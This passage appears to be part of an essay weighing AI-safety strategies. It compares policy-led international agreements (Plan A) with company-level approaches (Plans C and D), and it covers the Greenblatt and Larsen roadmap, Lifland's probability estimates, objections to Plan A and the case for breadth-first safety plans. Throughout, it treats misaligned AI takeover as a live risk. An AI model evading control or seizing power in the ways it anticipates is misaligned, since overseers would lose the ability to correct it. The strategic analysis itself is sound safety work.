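Greenblatt's advice to work on Plans C and D need not conflict with the recommendation for Plan A that he later helped to write. The recommendation is addressed to US policymakers, who can create political will, while a researcher at an AI company mostly has to work with whatever political will exists.

Campaigners are closer to policymakers than technical researchers are. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 points to the overall chance of avoiding takeover. If Plan D has a 37.5% chance of happening, technical researchers would have to cut takeover risk within it by about 1.25 points for the same gain.

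Some work does both. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, also wrote a roadmap for a responsible company in a Plan C world, this time assuming a lead of one to twelve months. The company would prepare, use AI systems for safety research once they are good enough, pause, and then hand over managing further AI development to systems it has reason to trust. Throughout, it would try to buy time, for example by having AI systems design technology for verifying international agreements, which would make Plan A easier to reach. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that misaligned takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome.

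The roadmap's preparation phase ends when AI roughly triples the effective labour going into AI research. Cotra estimated a four- to ninefold increase at Anthropic, so if the two measures are comparable, Anthropic is already past that phase. People who have been preparing methods for Plan C should now be testing them on the models that companies use internally.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its view of where to start. According to Hamamoto, the team wrote in August that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. Plan C+ could therefore lead to Plan A, which makes work on bills such as the SAFE AI Act more valuable than Plan C+'s 21% share suggests.

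### Objections to aiming for Plan A

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with critics that Plan A is worth pursuing only if alignment is hard enough to require it and feasible enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. According to a reply on behalf of Plan A's authors in the article's discussion, the agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before 2040. They also think Plan S, an indefinite halt, might be better than Plan A, but expect a halt to be even harder to maintain.

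A LessWrong commenter on *AI 2040* argued that the field should put most of its effort into preparing for unlikely futures in which political will suddenly appears. The commenter gave a 98% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control if AI companies continue as they are. On those odds, technical work within the current race is nearly worthless. A world where political will raised the chance of survival to 30% would have more impact weight than the current race, even if it were a tenth as likely. On Greenblatt's figures, a Plan A world would have to be almost four times as likely as a Plan D world to have the same weight. The commenter's conclusion follows from extreme pessimism, and most of the scenario's authors would have to reject it.

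Some preparation for Plan A still has to happen early, because governments can't sign an agreement they have no way to verify. Mowshowitz points out that Covid quickly made lockdowns and huge cash payments possible. Better plans in January 2020 would have been extremely valuable, he argues, even though almost everyone would have dismissed them. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, lists research that could help, but many of the projects would matter only if something like Plan A had already slowed AI greatly. At the midpoint odds, such a project has to be about four times as effective in its own scenario as a Plan D project is in its own to have the same expected value. Larsen also wants people to write out rival plans in the same detail. That work would be useful sooner, because it could expose problems in the plans that governments are more likely to follow.

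Plans C and D need alternatives too. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises plans that fail if any one of their assumptions is false. Its example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it describes as the best of the leading companies' plans but which depends on at least eight conditions. If each condition were 90% likely and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Adding a second plan with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one works to 68% if the two plans shared no conditions, or 58% if they shared four. A funder choosing a second plan to support should therefore check which assumptions it shares with the first.
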